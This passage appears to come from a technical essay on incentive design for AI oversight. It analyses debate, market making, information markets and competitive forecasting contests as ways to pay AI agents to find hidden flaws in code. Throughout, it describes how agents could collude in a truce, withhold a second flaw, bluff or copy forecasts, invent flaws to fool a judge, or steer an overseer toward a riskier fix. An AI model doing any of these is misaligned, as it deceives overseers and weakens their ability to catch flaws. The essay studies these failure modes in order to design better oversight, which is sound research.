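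The critic's procedure takes little work but has a low detection rate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it catches a lie with probability of at least 1/64, so an overseer would need about 190 debates to catch one with 95% confidence. At a flaw rate of 10%, following the procedure is worth about 0.003 per debate to the critic, which may be enough to justify the work. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that learns human judgments only by asking for them needs at least about ρᵐ of them. Higher rewards can make a debater willing to search but can't lower this minimum.

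### Should debate be zero-sum at all?

Vojtěch Kovařík argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that fully opposed payoffs are essential. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to stay silent if it makes both sides lose. More generally, when the two rewards don't have a fixed sum, both debaters have a reason to keep the total high, and exposing a flaw may lower it.

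Abram Demski came to the opposite conclusion later that year, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Under Demski's rules, the judge scores every turn. A player who makes an apparently decisive objection gets 1, the player it defeats loses 2, and a player who concedes gets 0. The purpose is to make an honest concession better than a lie. Suppose that the debate ends with probability p after each turn, and that the opponent refutes every lie if it gets the chance. If a refuted player loses L, a lie earns

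1 − (1 − p)L

With L = 1, as in a zero-sum game, this equals p, so lying always beats conceding. With L = 2, it equals 2p − 1, which is negative whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

This scheme rewards investigation less than an ordinary debate does, though Demski did not design it for that purpose. A critic that finds a flaw gets 1 instead of conceding and getting 0, so investigating is worth at most πd, or 0.08 in the running example. If the defender has probability f of defeating a true objection with a false one, the value falls to about πd(1 − 2f), which is zero at f = 50%.

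Demski accepts that Kovařík's worry applies whenever players can't count on each other's honesty. Every successful objection lowers the pair's combined score by one point, so the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a nervous player may resign at once. Even two honest players would concede as soon as they could, leaving few long debates to learn from. After a discussion with a reader, Demski added a note to the essay acknowledging that if liars can always find another convincing reply, a judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Demski also writes in the note, "I don't provide much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring."

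Kovařík's objection also applies to ordinary debates if searching lowers the searcher's payoff, because the payoffs then no longer sum to zero. A model that plays critic and defender equally often saves c for every two debates if both sides keep a truce and never investigate. In the running example with c = 0.05, this truce would be fragile, because it saves each agent 0.05 per pair of debates, while an agent that investigates as critic immediately gains 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. Copies of one model might still keep the truce by superrational reasoning, but they have less reason to if the trainer rewards each role separately.

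A reader of Kovařík's post added that agents with different priors could still make deals, no matter how opposed their goals are. Kovařík replied that this would be rare among copies of one system.

### Correct verdicts and selective disclosure

A critic wins by showing one flaw, so once it has found one, it has no reason to search for a second or to mention a second it has already noticed. The judge correctly rejects the code, but the developer repairs only the flaw that was shown and may release the code with the other still in it.

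Holland and colleagues study how much freedom a debater has to choose what the judge learns while still winning honestly. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance is to blame, although nobody asked about the cause. Their mathematical model uses doubly-efficient debate, in which the defender states a probability at each step. The defender shifts every probability slightly in one direction to signal something unrelated to the question. If the shift is small enough, an honest critic has no grounds to object at any single step, and the verdict is almost as reliable as before. But the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the judge has essentially the whole message.

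As a partial remedy, they let the critic also challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. A window of 100 steps can reveal a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single step. If this check can detect the shift, the defender has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning, while a defender that reports without any shift still wins at least 60% of the debates it deserves to win. The judge has to do more work to audit the whole window. The check compares only the defender's stated probabilities, so it gives a critic no reason to report a second flaw. An overseer who wants that flaw reported has to reward the critic for it separately.

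## Does a market on the judge's final belief pay for hidden flaws?

A debate critic gets the same reward for a narrow win as for an overwhelming one, and nothing extra for a second flaw. In Evan Hubinger's market making, the arguing agent gets more reward the further it moves a prediction of the judge's belief, so it can gain by showing that a flaw is less likely than it seemed. A critic assigned to attack the code can't gain that way.

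### The loop and the two losses

Suppose the question is whether a code change has a hidden flaw. In each round of the procedure in *AI safety via market making*, the predictor estimates how likely the judge is to end up answering yes. The adversary then writes an argument to move this estimate as far as possible in either direction, and can first query the predictor to test how an argument would change the estimate. Once the estimates stop changing, the judge reads all the arguments and states a final belief.

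Let pₜ be the predictor's estimate in round t, and h the judge's final belief. Training tries to make each model's *loss* as small as possible. The predictor's loss should be smallest when pₜ equals h, which is true of the cross-entropy

−h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ)

The adversary's loss is the movement it causes, with a minus sign:

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Hubinger got the idea for market making from an imaginary prediction market in which a trader can buy claims on an event and then act to change its probability. If the price is stable, no available action would change the probability much. In market making, the event is the judge answering yes and the actions are arguments. A stable estimate should then be what the judge would believe after hearing every argument.

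Hubinger also extends the scheme to open questions, where the predictor gives a probability for each answer the judge might write. This could help when the code has more than one flaw. If the question is whether the code has any flaw, showing a second one doesn't change the judge's belief once the judge is sure of the first. If the judge has to list the flaws instead, a second one changes the answer, so the adversary earns something for showing it.

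Nobody seems to have tested whether these losses make an adversary search. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* ran the loop without the reinforcement learning step, and *From Competition to Coordination* prompted its models to play the two roles and assumed both played in good faith.

### What a search earns

In the running example, 10% of changes have a flaw and a search finds 80% of the flaws that exist. Assume that the judge recognises every real flaw and that, for now, everyone can see whether the adversary has searched. If it finds a flaw, the estimate jumps from 10% to 100% and it earns 0.90. If it finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 2.2% and it earns 0.078. On average it earns

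0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.078 ≈ 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144

This matches the 14.4 cents that the investigator won in the compulsory bet, because someone who trades one claim at the old price wins the amount the price should have moved. Half of the 0.144 comes from finding flaws and half from finding none, and this split is the same at any flaw rate. If the predictor's estimates are right on average, its next estimate will on average equal its current one, so the upward and downward movements must balance.

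With flaw rate π and detection rate d, the expected movement is 2πd(1 − π). At a flaw rate of 1%, it is about 0.016. As in debate, a fixed reward scale gives the adversary less reason to search as flaws become rarer.

The trader in Hubinger's analogy has a somewhat different incentive, because it has a fixed budget. With one dollar and a price of 10 cents, a trader that has found a flaw can buy ten claims and make $9. A trader that has found nothing can bet against a flaw at 90 cents a claim, and makes about 9 cents. The expected profit is

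d(1 − π) + πd = d

or 80 cents per dollar at any flaw rate. Rare flaws pay so much more that this exactly makes up for their rarity. A trainer could reward the adversary in this way instead of by plain distance. The rewards would be very uneven, though, since at a flaw rate of 1% nearly all of them would come from fewer than one search in a hundred.

### What a settled estimate leaves unfound

When the estimate settles, the adversary's reward falls to zero. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) says this outright. It does no harm if searching is free, because the adversary will have looked everywhere before it runs out of arguments. If each search costs c, the adversary stops as soon as the movement it expects is smaller than c. With independent misses, a series of unsuccessful searches looks like this:

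| Search | Probability of a flaw beforehand | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.144 |
| Second | 2.2% | 0.034 |
| Third | 0.4% | 0.007 |

With c = 0.05, the adversary searches once. Out of 1,000 changes, 20 still have an undiscovered flaw, and the estimate for each of them has settled at 2.2%. With c = 0.15, the adversary never searches, and the estimate settles at 10% for every change. In both cases the estimates are right on average. But an estimate that settles at 10% could mean either that the judge has heard all the available evidence or that nobody thought it was worth searching.

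More generally, the adversary leaves an estimate q alone once

q(1 − q) < c/(2d)

The left side is the same term that gives forecasters a reason to investigate under the quadratic scoring rule. With c = 0.05 and d = 80%, the adversary ignores any estimate below about 3.2% or above about 96.8%.

The stopping rule can end the loop even sooner. *From Competition to Coordination* treats the market as settled when the last three predictions lie within 0.2 of one another. Two unsuccessful searches would move the estimate from 0.10 to 0.022 and then to 0.004, a total change of less than 0.1. The loop would stop at the same point if the adversary had not searched at all. For rare flaws, the tolerance has to be much smaller than the change a typical search causes.

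After training, Hubinger would deploy the predictor without the adversary. This is reasonable for questions where the predictor has learned to predict the arguments. But a flaw in new code may be unlike any in the predictor's training, and unless the predictor searches for the flaw, it can do no better than give the average. An overseer looking for hidden flaws would do better to keep the adversary running.

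The predictor could learn to search for flaws itself, but its incentive to do so is fragile. Its loss depends on the judge's final belief, so finding a flaw helps it only if the judge learns of it too. Suppose the predictor finds a flaw and predicts 100%. The adversary then has no reason to show the flaw, because doing so would not move the estimate. The judge may finish at 10%, in which case the predictor would have lost less by predicting 10%. A trainer could avoid this by showing the judge what the predictor found.

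### Searches that find nothing

The second half of the 0.144 is harder to earn than the first. An adversary that finds a flaw can point to the line, and the judge can run the code. If it finds nothing, it can only say that it looked, and the judge can't tell from that claim whether it did.

If the predictor and the judge believe an adversary that says it searched and found nothing, an idle adversary earns 0.078 every time by saying so. An adversary that really searches earns 0.144 on average, so searching adds only 0.066. If they ignore such statements, an idle adversary earns nothing, and one that searches earns only the 0.072 that comes from finding flaws. Either way, the incentive to search is about half of what it would be if the adversary could prove that it had searched. With c = 0.10, the adversary would search only if it could prove that it had.

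Ignoring null results also wastes information. An overseer should be less worried about a change that a good reviewer has checked without finding a flaw. If the judge ignores the reviewer's report, the estimate for that change stays at 10%, the same as for code nobody has reviewed.

Logs can help because they show which files the adversary opened and which tests it ran, and the judge can rerun some of those tests. But a log is better evidence of how much the adversary did than of how thoroughly it looked, since an adversary could learn to run many easy tests that were unlikely to fail.

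Hubinger suggests another safeguard, originally meant to catch lies of any kind. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary as it was when it wrote the argument, and in later rounds the adversary can question that copy or inspect its internal workings. If the first adversary falsely claimed to have searched, exposing this would move the estimate from 2.2% back to 10% and earn 0.078, possibly after only a few questions. Once the predictor learns that false claims get exposed, it should stop reacting to them, so they would earn nothing. This depends on being able to tell from the copy whether the first adversary really searched, which may be difficult.

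The fixed-budget reward depends much less on trust. At a flaw rate of 10%, 72 of the 80 cents come from finding flaws, so the adversary keeps most of its incentive even if nobody believes its null results.

### Selling information in small pieces

Market making resembles an older proposal in Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from a seller who has a lot of evidence. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the seller chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. Grace suggests paying the seller for changing the buyer's mind. A buyer might cheat by learning the truth and refusing to admit it, so Grace adds that the buyer can commit in advance to act on whatever belief they state.

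According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano eventually judged Grace's scheme untenable because a seller who plans ahead would split its information into ever smaller pieces. The reward is the distance each piece moves the probability, so splitting earns more only when some pieces move it back the other way. If every piece points the same way, moving the probability from 10% to 100% earns 0.90 whether it takes one step or fifty.

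Suppose the adversary has done a search whose result will move the estimate from 10% to either 100% or 2.2%. It releases the evidence gradually, so that the estimate moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches one of those values. The estimate starts 90 steps below the upper value and about 7.8 above the lower one. By a standard result on random walks, it takes an average of 90 × 7.8, or about 700 steps, to reach either. Each step earns 0.01, so the adversary collects about 7 on average, instead of the 0.144 it would get by revealing the result all at once, even though the predictor is right on average throughout. Real evidence may not divide so finely, but an adversary that cares about its total reward has a reason to try to release it gradually.

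Such an adversary would have a much stronger incentive to search, but also an incentive to keep the judge in doubt for as long as possible. Paying it the square of each movement might fix this. In this example, its expected payment would then be about 0.07 whether it revealed everything at once or in 700 steps.

Hubinger's answer is to train the adversary to be *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about its loss in the current round. It should then immediately reveal everything that pushes the estimate in its chosen direction. Hubinger considers this requirement "more of a feature than a bug", because nearly every training method needs some kind of myopia. Debate, for instance, needs agents that don't sacrifice one debate to gain in another. In debate, an overseer would have to work out how far ahead an agent plans, whereas in market making it would only have to detect whether the agent plans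 beyond the current step. Hubinger expects the second task to be easier, but the methods for detecting such planning are only proposals.

Myopia also limits how much an adversary will investigate. If a search takes three rounds and earns a reward only in the third, an adversary that optimizes only for the current round's reward will never begin. The designer therefore has to let it finish a whole search within a single round, however long that takes.

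### A settled belief can be wrong

A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that a judge who has stopped changing their mind may still have the wrong answer. Hubinger agrees that market making shares this problem with debate, because a false argument may convince people more than any true one.

It also affects the incentive to search. An adversary that invents a flaw earns 0.90 if it permanently convinces the judge. If this works more than 16% of the time, inventing flaws earns more than searching for real ones, even if searching is free and everyone trusts null results. With the fixed-budget reward, the threshold is only about 9%. The main protection is that exposing an invention in a later round also earns 0.90, by bringing the estimate back down from 100% to 10%. An invented flaw therefore survives only if refuting it costs more than 0.90 or the judge doesn't follow the refutation.

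Another reader argued that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. Suppose the question is the total of a list of 1,000 numbers, and each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. Two debaters can narrow a disagreement about the total to a single addition in about ten steps. In market making, the judge has no opponent's claim to rely on and would need around a thousand arguments to reach the total.

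*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* avoids this problem by letting arguments cite the predictor's own answers to simpler questions. With one version of this rule, Hubinger proves that an optimal predictor can correctly answer any question that a computer program is guaranteed to settle. But the proof assumes that the models are arbitrarily strong and, like the original theorem about debate, doesn't account for the effort of investigating.

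### Paying for missing context

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example of a seller who withholds context. One fact raises the buyer's estimate of an event from 10% to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability their forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the event occurs, the first fact alone improves this score by 1.39, while both facts together improve it by only 0.69. Averaged over both outcomes, using the buyer's estimate after each disclosure, the gains are 0.31 and 0.04. A buyer who pays for apparent usefulness therefore pays about seven times as much for the first fact alone, which is misleading, as for both facts together.

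Their first remedy is for markets in which people buy information. A well-known problem with such markets is that buyers can't judge a piece of information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* proposes having a language model inspect the information for the buyer and keep no long-term memory of anything it doesn't buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make the inspection recursive. Before buying a claim, the model can request information about it from the same market, and then information about the answer, down to a fixed depth. In the example, the model would request context on the first fact, another seller could offer the second, and the model would take the right estimate, 20%, into account when valuing the first.

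The model also has to keep the information it buys at the deeper levels. Suppose a buyer is choosing between rice and legumes, and learns that legumes are toxic when raw. A seller then adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the model uses this only to decide whether the first warning is worth buying and then discards it, the buyer avoids legumes and eats the less healthy rice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if the model keeps everything it buys, the buyer expects to do at least as well as under any other protocol that relies only on purchased information.

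They say that this protocol suits sellers who can cheaply retrieve something they already know, but not cases where information is expensive to generate. Hidden flaws are usually expensive to find. In the running example, a seller finds a flaw in 8% of its searches, so it would have to charge at least 12.5c per flaw to cover its costs. It could charge less if buyers also paid for null results, but buyers can't tell from a null result how hard the seller looked.

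For training AI systems, they propose a second mechanism, which generalises market making. Copies of one model, in sequence, each add a piece of information or decline to. At the end, the evaluator uses everything now known to judge how much each contribution improved the decision, and gives each copy a *marginal-value reward* equal to that improvement minus the cost of providing the information.

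In the same example, the first copy might disclose only the fact that raises the estimate to 40%. If a second copy adds the other fact, the evaluator can see that moving from 10% to 40% made the forecast worse. The first copy's reward is then −0.05 and the second's is 0.09. A copy that disclosed both facts would earn 0.04, so honesty earns a higher reward if someone will supply the missing context. Splitting information into small pieces doesn't help either, because the improvements add up to the same total however many steps there are.

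Suppose the second copy doesn't know the other fact and has to look it up. In the example, that fact has a one-third chance of lowering the estimate to 20%, which would earn the second copy 0.092, and a two-thirds chance of raising it to 50%, which would earn it 0.020. Looking it up is worth about 0.044 on average, if nobody infers anything from the first copy's silence. If it costs more than that, the second copy won't look, and a first copy that knew both facts can disclose only one and keep its 0.31.

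Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the later copies stay silent. They therefore earn nothing. This doesn't matter when the later copies already know everything the first copy knows, as the model assumes, because they can respond at once to any misleading disclosure. But if they have to search to find out whether something is missing, they are in the same position as the checker in the inspection game.

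Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show that true information may stay hidden because of the cost of defending it. In their example, one fact correctly shows that the evaluator should change a decision. A second fact misleadingly refutes the first at little cost, and a third would answer the refutation at a cost of 100. The first copy expects to lose the exchange, so it says nothing. A code reviewer might similarly keep quiet about a real back door if a rival could easily reply that the program never reaches that line, and proving otherwise would take days. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the resulting loss is never much larger than the cost of defending the truth, but they haven't done so yet.

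Collusion is another risk because the rewards are not zero-sum, so a fixed group of copies could cooperate to maximise their total reward. One proposed remedy is to always allow one more copy to join and expose the collusion. The newcomer would need to expect a reward that outweighs the effort of finding out what the others are hiding.

### When the market can settle on the truth

These rewards all depend on what a judge or evaluator ends up believing. A market can instead pay out on the ground truth, but only if the truth eventually becomes known. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point to one such mechanism, which Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2009. It rewards agents for information according to how that information influences the price in a prediction market.

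Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that, for a broad class of claims, the price in such a market approaches the value that someone with all the traders' information would give. This holds in every equilibrium, even if traders plan ahead and trade slowly or try to mislead one another. With an automated market maker that pays for improvements in a forecast's score, a trader who pushes the price away from the truth and later back gains nothing from the two trades together. However, Ostrovsky's traders have their information before the market opens, so the theorem doesn't establish that anyone would pay c to get it.

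## Do forecasting contests between AI agents pay for research?

If the true outcome will eventually be known, an overseer can score agents' forecasts against it. In the contest Hudson designed, agents earn more by forecasting better than their rivals. The theory assumes that agents get their knowledge for free, so it doesn't show whether they would pay for it. When a cost is added, the result is fairly encouraging, provided that no agent can see another's forecast before making its own.

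### Forecasts that change what happens

Hudson studied a different problem, that a forecast can influence the event it describes. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecaster reports more than 70%, the patient gets the care and the forecast turns out far too high. The forecaster scores best by reporting exactly 70%, which denies the patient the care.

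The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each choice, and then decide, but it can only check the forecast for the choice it makes. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster gets the patient treated and expects a score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. If the forecaster falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds the care and never discovers the lie. The forecaster then expects 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, because a death that is 90% likely is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast.

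Hudson's solution is to use at least two agents and give agent i the score

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − (average of s(pⱼ) over the other agents) + h

Here s is a proper scoring rule, and h is an amount that doesn't depend on agent i's own report. Hudson mostly sets h to zero, so the agents' scores sum to zero and nobody gains from a more predictable outcome. If both forecasters lie about the extra care, each scores zero. If one of them tells the truth instead, the hospital provides the care and the honest forecaster gets the higher score.

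The main theorem assumes that all agents know the true probabilities and that the decision-maker judges each option by the most favorable forecast for it. Under these assumptions, in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the option it would have picked with full knowledge, and every agent reports honestly about that option. Hudson also proves that any rule that achieves this and treats all outcomes alike must have the form above.

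A lemma used in the proof, that every agent's expected score is zero in equilibrium, matters more for research. An agent that knows the true probabilities and reports them can't do worse than its rivals on average, so no agent expects less than zero. Since the scores sum to zero, no agent can expect more either.

Kilgour and Gerchak had already proposed this formula in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). It compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others' scores. The forecasting platform Metaculus makes the same comparison in its Peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's.

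### What research earns when reports are sealed

Suppose two agents submit sealed forecasts of whether a code change has a hidden flaw, and the overseer later finds out whether it does, regardless of what they forecast. Neither agent can affect its rival's score, so each tries only to raise its own.

In the running example, an agent that hasn't investigated reports 10%, and on average falls short of a perfect score by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. If it investigates, it finds a flaw 8% of the time and then loses nothing. The other 92% of the time it reports 2.2% and expects to lose about 0.021. Its average loss is therefore 0.020, an improvement of

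0.090 − 0.020 = 0.070

This is exactly what the agent would earn from the research if it had no rival. With a reward scale of K, the agent investigates if 0.070K is greater than c. In general, the improvement is πd(1 − π)²/(1 − πd). At a flaw rate of 1%, this is only about 0.008, so K would have to be about nine times larger for the agent to investigate at the same c.

With K = 1 and c = 0.05, the agents' expected payoffs are:

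| | Second agent investigates | Second agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| First agent investigates | −0.05 each | First 0.02, second −0.07 |
| First agent does not | First −0.07, second 0.02 | 0 each |

As in a debate where both sides choose their own answers, each agent gains by investigating, whether or not the other does, but both would be better off if neither investigated. The gain here is 0.02, and adding more agents doesn't weaken the incentive.

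Unlike market making, the contest keeps its full incentive to investigate even if nobody trusts a null result. An idle agent that reports 2.2% when it believes 10% lowers its expected score by 0.006.

The scoring rule also affects the incentive. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper rules encourage honest reports equally well, but some encourage research more than others. In the running example, research improves a logarithmic score by 0.229 at a flaw rate of 10% and by 0.042 at 1%. This is a drop by a factor of about 5.5, compared with nearly nine for the quadratic score. The logarithmic score is therefore more suitable for rare flaws, but an agent that reports 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the logarithmic and quadratic rules are each best for motivating research in some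 circumstances.

Whatever the rule, the reward should depend on how much better one forecast is than another. In the model in *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, agents who care mainly about beating a rival exaggerate their forecasts towards 0 or 1. If only the better forecast wins a prize, an idle agent could report 0% every time. Out of 1,000 changes, it would beat an honest investigator on all 900 clean ones, because the investigator would report 2.2% on those.

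### Paying agents to enter

If both agents investigate, each expects a score of zero and a payoff of −c, so companies would stay out if they could, as the no-trade theorems predict.

An overseer can solve this by paying each agent a fixed amount of at least c to take part. This raises every payoff in the table equally, so investigating remains each agent's best choice. The payment is the term h in Hudson's formula. The preprint allows only a constant h, while the published version allows any function of the other agents' reports. Setting h to zero is mainly a simplification, although Hudson's result on searching a large set of options in stages relies on it.

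Kilgour and Gerchak likewise allowed for outside subsidies to each forecaster. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) instead assumes that people enjoy betting enough to accept an expected loss. In one of its examples, a player who bets only for profit stays out whenever they are poorly informed. An AI agent's owner is unlikely to accept a loss for the agent's enjoyment, so a fixed payment is needed to make taking part worthwhile.

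The payment shouldn't be too large. With K = 1, an agent that doesn't investigate expects to lose 0.07 to rivals that do, so a payment between 0.05 and 0.07 attracts agents that will investigate and keeps out those that won't. Agents might also enter under several names. Lambert and colleagues note that Kilgour and Gerchak's rule already encourages this, and a payment per entrant strengthens the incentive, because a company could investigate once, submit the same forecast under ten names and collect ten payments. A developer that runs all the agents itself doesn't have this problem.

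The fixed payment also matters. If the overseer instead paid agents for improving on its own initial forecast, they would again prefer some decisions to others, because they would earn most where that forecast was worst.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest for AI forecasters, outside developers competed for $50,000 in prizes, and 173 bots, including Metaculus's own, forecast on 297 scored questions. Metaculus reports that the winning bot ran several research processes in parallel, but doesn't credit them with its success. Other evidence on whether research helped is mixed. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots that used more research providers in the fall 2025 contest tended to have higher total scores, with a correlation of 0.42. But Metaculus's *FutureEval spring results* compared eleven bots that used the same model with different search tools, and found no difference in their scores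 beyond noise. These contests are about public events, and a news search can find much of the evidence, so they are weak evidence about research into hidden flaws.

### Copying and bluffing

Now suppose the second agent sees the first agent's report before making its own, with K = 1 and c = 0.05 as before. The first agent can report 10%, 2.2%, or 100%, but it can report 100% only if it shows the flaw.

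If the first agent shows a flaw, the second also reports 100% and they draw. If the first reports 2.2% after a real search, the second is better off copying that number, because another search would improve its score by only about 0.017.

But the second agent can't always copy in equilibrium. If it did, the first agent would always draw and would have no reason to spend 0.05 on a search. It could report 2.2% without looking. The second agent would then do better to investigate, which would earn it about 0.077 before costs.

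Constant bluffing can't be an equilibrium either. If the first agent always reported 2.2% without searching, the second would always investigate, and the first would expect to lose about 0.077. If the first agent searched, it would expect to lose only about 0.065, with 0.05 from the search and 0.015 from flaws that it missed and its rival found.

Both agents therefore have to be unpredictable. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which the first agent searches about 43% of the time and otherwise bluffs. When the second agent sees a report of 2.2%, it investigates about 80% of the time. Otherwise it only partly believes the report and forecasts 6.8%. The first agent expects to lose about 0.062 and the second roughly breaks even, so each would prefer to go second.

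If the agents' misses are independent, at least one of them finds an existing flaw about 76% of the time when reports are not sealed, compared with 96% when they are. The unsealed result is also worse for the overseer than assigning one agent to search. That agent would find the flaw 80% of the time with a single search, while the two agents carry out an average of 1.2 searches between them.

Copying has been a problem in real contests. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot copying the visible median forecast would have finished first in one of its tournaments and won about 15% of the prize pool. Ten more bots like it would almost certainly have taken most of the money while contributing nothing. Metaculus responded by hiding the median for the first part of each question. Using two past tournaments, it estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of the time would leave even a bot that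 guessed during the hidden period and copied afterwards in the bottom half.

### When agents know different things

Hudson's theorem requires all the agents to know the same true probabilities. Research undermines this condition, because an agent investigates to learn something its rivals don't know. Even if two agents search, one finds a flaw that the other misses in 3.2% of all changes, or about a third of the flawed ones.

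These differences can bring back the incentive to steer decisions. Suppose an overseer is choosing between two fixes for a bug, one in Python and one in C. Both agents know that the Python version has a 3% chance of a flaw. One agent has studied the C version and puts its risk at 5%, while the other hasn't and says 10%. If both are honest, the overseer picks the Python version and they draw. But if the better-informed agent reports 2.9% for the C version, the overseer picks that one. Understating the risk lowers that agent's expected score by about 0.0004, but the rival's less accurate forecast lowers the rival's by 0.0025. So the better-informed agent comes out ahead by steering the overseer to the riskier fix.

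The theorem's decision rule can also be dangerous here. If one agent finds a flaw and reports 100%, while the other misses it and reports 2.2%, an overseer that acts on the more favorable forecast will release the code. Hudson proves that with two agents, a decision-maker with standard preferences can use the average forecast instead, but this proof also assumes that both agents know the truth.

Unlike the hospital, which can't find out what would have happened to a patient under the other choice, the overseer of a coding agent can audit code that it never releases. If it scores the forecasts for both fixes regardless of which one it chooses, the better-informed agent loses by exaggerating and gains nothing from the choice. The sealed contest then rewards both honesty and research, no matter how much the agents' information differs. This works only if the overseer has the resources for audits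 that reveal the truth.

Hudson suggests that differences in information are less of a concern when both forecasters are in the same model. Copies start with the same knowledge but can find different things when they search. They may also reason that both will act the same way. Each would then expect to tie whatever it reports, so investigating would only lower its payoff by c. This superrational reasoning made copies check more in the volunteer's dilemma, but here it would stop them from checking at all. A developer could avoid this by scoring each agent against forecasts that a different model had already made.

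### Would repeated reports bring out everything the agents know?

Hudson searched at length for a rule that would make agents with private information honest from the start, and now doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that a forecast is scored only if the decision-maker picks the option it describes. If an overseer releases code only when the average risk forecast is low, a release suggests that the rival found nothing. An agent therefore has an incentive to report a lower risk than its own evidence supports.

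Hudson has conjectured that, under some combination of scoring and decision rules, agents with a common prior who kept making public forecasts would come to agree on one that reflects all their private information. This resembles Aumann's agreement theorem, which assumes that agents report honestly. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the main obstacle is that an agent might mislead its rivals early and profit from their mistakes later.

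In the standard prediction market design, each report earns the improvement in score over the report before it. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) finds that when agents look further ahead than their next report, such rewards often lead to "reticence or deception". Whether they do depends on how the agents' information is related. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) summarizes a result that bluffing doesn't pay when the agents' signals are independent of each other once the truth is given, as when two agents search for the same flaw and one missing it doesn't make the other more or less likely to miss it. But bluffing can pay when the signals are independent before the truth is given and matter mainly in combination.

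For example, suppose a program crashes only if one function mishandles empty input and another part of the program sends it some. Each is 50% likely, so the chance of a flaw is 25%. One agent knows whether the first is true, and its rival knows whether the second is. If the first agent reports immediately, it moves the forecast to 50% or 0%, which earns it 0.0625 on average under the quadratic rule. If it waits for its rival to report honestly, it can settle the question, which earns it 0.125 on average. So each agent would rather wait for the other. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) analyzes the same choice under the logarithmic rule, for an agent that can report both before and after its rival.

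Even if the conjecture is true, it might not help to reward research. Once the agents agree, their final forecasts are identical, so an overseer that scored only those forecasts would give every agent zero, whether or not it had investigated. The overseer could instead score only the first, sealed reports and require agents to submit their evidence with them. It could then combine the evidence itself, without relying on the agents to share what they know in later rounds.

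## How large a subsidy is needed when the truth later comes out?

A forecasting contest whose scores sum to zero rewards research only among agents that have already entered, so the overseer has to add a fixed payment to attract entrants. The overseer can instead fund the scores with outside money and pay agents for improving on a public starting forecast. The subsidy needed then depends on how much an investigation reveals.

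### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson set out the standard design. In Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a sponsor posts an opening probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Whoever does so receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, an agent that moves the probability of a flaw from p₀ to p receives

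b ln(p/p₀) if there is a flaw, and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if there is not

where b is a number that the sponsor chooses. A negative result means that the agent pays. An agent that repeats the current probability gets nothing, so copying earns nothing. One that knows more than the current probability reflects expects a profit, so it has a reason to take part without an entry payment.

The no-trade theorems don't apply because the sponsor subsidizes the market. The design works even with a single informed trader, because the sponsor always takes the other side of the trade.

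In practice, software usually runs the rule as a market in claims that pay $1 if there is a flaw. A *cost function* sets the price. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the version for a single yes-or-no claim. If traders have bought n claims so far, then

C(n) = b ln(e^((n + a)/b) + 1)

and an agent that raises the number from n to n′ pays C(n′) − C(n). The constant a sets the opening price. The current price is the slope of C:

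price = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n + a)/b))

The number b is the *liquidity parameter*. Moving the price from 10% to 20% takes a purchase of about 0.81b claims, so a larger b lets an informed agent buy more claims before the price reaches the agent's own estimate.

Each trader's payment covers the previous trader's score, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the last report and the first. If there is a flaw and the price ends at 100%, the sponsor loses b ln(1/p₀). When the opening price p₀ is below 50%, this is the most the sponsor can lose, however many agents trade.

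### What an investigation earns

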